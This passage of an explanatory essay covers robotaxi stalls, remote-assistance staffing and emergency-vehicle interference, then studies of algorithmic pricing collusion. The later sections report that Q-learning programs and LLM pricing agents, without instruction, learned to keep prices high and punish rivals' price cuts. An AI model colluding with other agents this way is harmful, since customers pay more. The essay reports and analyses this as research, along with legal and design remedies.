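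The order in which stuck robotaxis are helped matters because, as Smith points out, some were blocking others. If three are stuck in one lane, helping the last car first frees none of them. A system that handles each car separately could easily make this mistake.

Waymo (2026) said in a February post that it had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each worker can answer one request per minute and 100 requests arrive every minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than four minutes for an answer. Stalled cars don't reach any more dark traffic signals, which limits the number of requests, but cars stuck behind them may also need help.

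Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. A car's request for confirmation is a reasonable precaution when one traffic light is broken but causes trouble when hundreds fail together. A Waymo lawyer said in Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* that in such conditions a car should sometimes go ahead without confirmation.

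Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. The company can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send confirmation requests less often. It told the city's supervisors that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but gave no numbers.

Hiring extra staff is an expensive way to prepare for a rare event. If Waymo employed 50 more remote workers around the clock at $20 an hour, it would spend about $8.8 million a year. If 829 cars each lost $30 an hour in fares for six hours, the company would lose about $150,000. Lost fares alone would justify the extra staff only if there were nearly 60 such evenings a year. A software change could be worthwhile with far fewer, and so could extra staff if the company might lose its permit after another bad evening.

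A car stalling because of a bad queue is a technical fault, but the company chooses how much spare capacity to keep. The delay to bus passengers and others is therefore another one-sided externality.

More staff would not solve every problem. A Waymo illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The senator asked seven companies how often remote workers help their cars, and all seven refused to say. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance.

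### In the way of an ambulance

Robotaxis can delay ambulances and fire engines even when there is no power cut. On 1 March 2026, an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin encountered a Waymo in the road. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* describes the car inching forward without clearing the way until a police officer got in and drove it off. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way.

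Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he didn't believe the incident had affected any patients. He had also raised his concerns with Waymo. The quick response is good evidence that this delay did no harm, but a stalled Waymo in San Francisco had held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Similar incidents have happened before and have involved companies other than Waymo. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars that year, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). In Las Vegas, some Zoox cars got stuck in an area that police had blocked off, and resolving the problem took about ten minutes even with remote help.

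Firefighters who find a stalled car may have to try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker, and finally move the car themselves. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars during the power cut and that first responders had moved two. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Smith writes that first responders in cities like San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives apologised and agreed that the companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

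Since 1 July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This limits how much operators can save on staff, because they need enough people to answer calls during a crisis. A quick answer doesn't guarantee that anyone can move the car, however.

### Charges and data

NACTO's guide recommends that cities charge robotaxi companies fees that cover their use of kerb space and the cost of managing their cars, including the time first responders spend on training and incidents. The guide doesn't report that any city has adopted these fees for robotaxis.

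A fee based on the city's own costs might not reduce cruising. In the two-company example, a cruising car causes $20 of delay an hour, but the city may spend nothing on it. A charge for each empty mile would directly change the company's choice. If a waiting car covers 10 miles an hour while cruising, any charge above 10 cents a mile would make parking the better choice for companies with 10% of the traffic, and any charge above 26 cents would do the same for those with 2%. The city wouldn't have to charge the full value of the delay, which is $2 a mile.

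If robotaxis wait at the kerb instead of in a car park, a kerb charge by itself could add to traffic by giving companies a reason to keep the cars moving. A mileage charge by itself could fill the kerb with waiting cars, so a city would probably need both. The city could also charge by the minute when a stalled car blocks a lane, which would give companies a reason to pay for spare staff.

All of these charges need data. NACTO advises cities to ask for at least:

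- a map of the service area
- the number of cars on the streets
- the miles driven with and without passengers
- details of incidents
- the start and end points of trips.

It recommends two free standards for sharing such data. The Mobility Data Specification covers the status, location and routes of vehicles, and the Curb Data Specification covers kerb rules and how vehicles use the kerb. Cities can also use these standards to send information to the companies. For example, NACTO suggests automatic notices to keep robotaxis away from an emergency. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to such notices, but at the March hearing the company's representative wouldn't commit to this.

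NACTO thinks companies are unlikely to provide all of this data unless the law requires it. They may have legitimate reasons to keep some of it private, since trip data can reveal where a passenger lives and where a rival could find customers. These reasons are weaker for a list of when and where cars blocked a public road, which is the information San Francisco most wants the regulator to release.

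### Who can make the rules

Cities have to deal with stalled robotaxis but often have little power over them. According to NACTO, Florida and Texas bar cities from regulating robotaxis at all. California runs the permit system itself, while Washington and Illinois are likely to give local governments some authority.

In 2026, San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's application to expand its service. It said that stalled cars could block buses and trams, as they had in San Francisco, that Waymo would harm the taxi trade, and that cities should have a say in whether robotaxis operate on their streets.

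In August, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They found that the objections were not valid grounds for a protest, because road safety is the responsibility of the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and questions of local control belong in a separate rulemaking. The staff therefore didn't decide whether San Diego's concerns were justified.

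Waymo argued that a city veto would create a patchwork of local rules, and that the commission had already refused to grant one. Such a patchwork would be difficult to manage because one robotaxi trip can cross several city boundaries. The application had 29 supporters, including organisations for blind people, cyclists' groups and Mothers Against Drunk Driving. They cited fewer collisions and better access to transport for people with disabilities, benefits that a city might lose if it kept robotaxis out to protect its taxi trade.

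Uniform rules can still be strong. San Francisco has asked the state to require every operator to write an emergency plan suited to its fleet size, consult local agencies about it and test it with them if they ask. Waymo told the commission that its own improvements were enough and that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules.

Until the state decides, cities must use the powers they already have. Robotaxi companies need local approval for many of the sites where they store and charge their cars, and NACTO suggests that cities use these decisions to obtain data. The sites' location also matters, because a depot close to where people want rides can reduce the distance cars drive empty.

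## Pricing software, where cooperation harms the public

Cooperation between cars on a road usually benefits other people too, but when sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, their customers pay more. Two sellers can therefore be in a real dilemma even though everyone else would prefer that they not cooperate.

Many sellers let software set their prices. A study of more than 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) cite this study in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, for which they built a simulated market to test whether two pricing programs would learn to cooperate.

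### A dilemma between two sellers

In this market, two firms each sell one product, which costs $1 to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, and each customer buys from one of them or from neither. Firm 1's share of the potential customers is

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices. If each firm considers only the current period, both charge $1.47, the competitive price. They still make a profit because the products differ, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some of its customers. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.93. The formula gives these profits per 1,000 potential customers:

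| Seller's price | Rival charges $1.93 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.93 | $337 | $115 |
| $1.47 | $368 | $222 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging the high price is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Customers also gain from a purchase when the product is worth more to them than they pay. By economists' standard measure for this kind of demand, their gains total $718 if both firms charge $1.47 and $323 if both charge $1.93. Cooperation earns the two sellers about $230 more in total but costs their customers about $395.

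### How the programs learned to retaliate

Each program learned from its profits by the same rule as the players in Gathering, with a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, but kept its estimates in a table instead of a neural network. It chose among 15 prices from $1.43 to $1.97 and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 estimates, and the program updated only one estimate per period.

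At first, both programs picked all their prices at random. The share of random choices fell to 67% after 100,000 periods and to 2% after a million. Neither program had instructions to cooperate, or any way to communicate except through its prices.

Once the pricing programs' behaviour had settled, the firms' profits were on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With other learning settings, the figure was between 70% and 90%. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often $1.78, about 21% above the competitive price.

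Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. In the next period, the other program cut its own price. If both had been charging $1.78, the other program went down to about $1.54, however deep the forced cut had been. The first program also kept its price low, just above its rival's, and in most cases both were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

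This is conditional cooperation, and the programs learned it by trial and error. They never learned permanent retaliation, because one program's random experiments would eventually have triggered it. Independent learners did badly in Harvest and Cleanup, but these sellers had an easier task because there were only two of them, and each could see the other's exact price and respond in the next period.

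### Learning time and language models

One objection is that the programs learned too slowly to matter in practice. With moderate experimentation, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, and that at that rate settling would take 97 years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that prices begin to rise much earlier. *Convergence to collusion* replaces their learning rule with a more recent one, soft actor-critic, to speed up learning.

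Language models avoid the problem because they have already been trained on other data. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in the same kind of market. They prompted each model to maximise long-term profit. After each period they gave it both prices and its own sales, but they didn't give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was also a program. Pairs of these agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level.

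Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A business could easily write the first prompt without any thought of collusion.

The models wrote out their reasoning before setting a price, and those with the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset a run to an earlier point and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another run. The agent then set a substantially higher price. In the 2026 version of the paper, the main results also hold for OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different kinds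 of pricing agent.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) used this market in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, both firms settled into a band around the monopoly price within 23 periods. The researchers then continued each of those three markets for ten more periods under three conditions. When both original agents stayed, both firms' prices were in the band in all 30 periods. When a new agent replaced one of them, both prices were in the band in only 9 of 30 periods, and when new agents replaced both, in only 1.

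Customers didn't benefit from the change of agents. The new agents started near the highest price in the instructions, which was above the monopoly price, so they ended the coordination by charging even more. Five markets are too few to show how often this would happen, but the pilot suggests that replacing a pricing agent wouldn't necessarily restore competition.

### More realistic markets

A second objection is that real markets are less orderly than a simulation with two identical firms and fixed demand. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications, and prices stayed high in all of them. The profit gain fell from 85% to 64% with three firms and to 56% with four. It was 70% when demand varied widely at random, and 76% when one firm's costs were half the other's.

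Using different learning methods had a larger effect. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) tested pairs of algorithms over 250,000 rounds. Prices stayed above the competitive level only when both firms used UCB, a type of algorithm that favours prices that have earned well or that it has seldom tried. Pairs of different algorithms rarely kept prices high. Cooperation between programs may therefore depend on whether rivals happen to choose similar software.

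People may also stop using the software. In an experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could let an algorithm set their prices. Many did at first, but fewer did as they gained experience, and prices fell in later games. However, software developers say that a large majority of their customers let the programs run without human intervention.

### German petrol stations

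The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge and what they pay for fuel.

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the method in a summary that is also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They looked for sudden changes in four things:

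- how often a station changed its price each day
- how fast it responded to competitors
- how it responded to crude oil prices
- how it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the four measures of its behaviour had their sharpest changes within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software came onto the market.

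A station might also adopt software because its local market was already changing, which would make the software look more effective than it was. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's headquarters may help all its stations pay for new software regardless of local conditions.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15% overall. Stations without a local competitor saw no increase, which suggests that the software did not work mainly by predicting demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

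| Stations in a two- or three-station market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Some adopted | no increase |
| All adopted | almost 40% higher than where none did |

The 40% figure comes from Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted article. A notice for a 2024 talk by Ershov, published by the marketing research institute MSI (2024), gives 30%. *Convergence to collusion* gives almost a third, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still quotes a 2020 draft's figure of 28% for two-station markets. All these figures indicate a substantial rise in margins.

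The contrast in the table suggests that one cooperative agent can't achieve much alone. In two-station markets, margins didn't rise when only one station adopted the software, even though a lone adopter controls half the stations, a larger share than most robotaxi companies could hope for on a road. If its program keeps the price high, the other station can take its customers, as in the $115 cell of the simulated market. If it retaliates against a price cut, the person who runs the other station may not notice the connection. The lone program may also have learned to compete. Either way, the difficulty of getting an unresponsive co-player to cooperate protects drivers who buy petrol, though it is a problem for a courteous car company.

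Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits a punishment strategy, because a station has little to gain from a price cut that it expects its rivals to match immediately.

The two stations in a market may have used the same software, however. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations used software from one developer, a2i Systems. If one company's software sets both prices, the case is closer to a single designer controlling every agent, and the high margins are weaker evidence of what independently designed programs can learn. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software to settle this, and say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any firm in the study.

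### Collusion or a mistake

Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when firms keep them high by rewarding each other for doing so and punishing undercutting. Otherwise, the pricing programs may have failed to find a more profitable price. The distinction matters because better programs would correct that mistake by undercutting but might become even better at collusion.

There is good evidence of collusion in the simulated market. The programs punished a forced price cut, and they priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish. The profit gain also fell to 16% when they gave future profits much less weight. In about half of the main experiment's runs, neither program could have earned more by responding differently to the prices that actually occurred. In the other runs, the profit they missed was usually very small, so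 a cleverer rival would have had little to exploit.

The evidence that language models collude on prices is mixed. Fish and colleagues found that their agents responded to a rival's low price by cutting their own for several periods, with the cuts gradually shrinking, much as the programs of Calvano and colleagues did. But in the two markets where *Sticky Collusion* found no collusion, prices stayed above the monopoly level. Prices that high reduce the sellers' own profits, so they look more like a mistake than collusion, though customers pay too much in both cases.

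### The law in 2026

Competition law has mostly prohibited agreements between competitors, not high prices. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* recounts how the UK competition authority acted against two poster sellers on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other and had programmed their software to carry out the agreement. There is no such agreement when programs arrive at high prices independently. According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break the competition laws of most countries.

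Firms face greater legal risk if they share pricing software. In July 2026, a US appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels to go ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). The plaintiffs say the hotels gave confidential data to a common pricing platform, knew that their competitors were doing the same, and usually followed the platform's recommendations. The court decided only that these claims, if true, would be enough for a case.

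California's AB 325 has restricted "common pricing algorithms" since January 2026. It defines these as methods that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. Mondaq's *Enforcers' Intensifying Focus On Algorithmic Pricing Tools* calls this definition broad. The definition still probably doesn't cover two firms whose separately developed programs read each other's public prices, as in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues.

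### Counting the customers

Several methods that make agents cooperate in games would make these sellers charge more. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained their cooperative policy on the sum of both players' rewards, which for the two sellers is greatest at a price of $1.93. Their conditional agent would then maintain that price by punishing the other seller for undercutting it.

A designer could prevent this by including customers in the sum. Suppose two programs choose the price that maximises both firms' profits plus w times the customers' gains. The demand formula gives these prices:

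| Weight on customers' gains (w) | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1.93 |
| 0.5 | $1.77 |
| 0.89 | $1.47 |
| 1 | $1.00 |

Giving customers half the weight of the sellers lowers the price only to about the level that Calvano and colleagues' programs reached on their own. Customers need a weight of 0.89 to do as well as they would if the sellers competed. With equal weight, the price equals the cost and the sellers earn nothing, so no firm would choose that setting. In this market, it's easier and safer not to train the agents to cooperate at all.

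Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. Conditional cooperation would fail that test, although the same strategy could help two robotaxi companies share a road. Cooperation between robotaxi companies could still harm passengers, though. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents selling several products divided the market between them. Two robotaxi companies could similarly learn to stay out of each other's districts, which would reduce traffic between their fleets but leave passengers with only one company in each district. An engineer training one company's cars to cooperate with another's would need to include the effects on passengers and other road users in the reward, or at least measure them.
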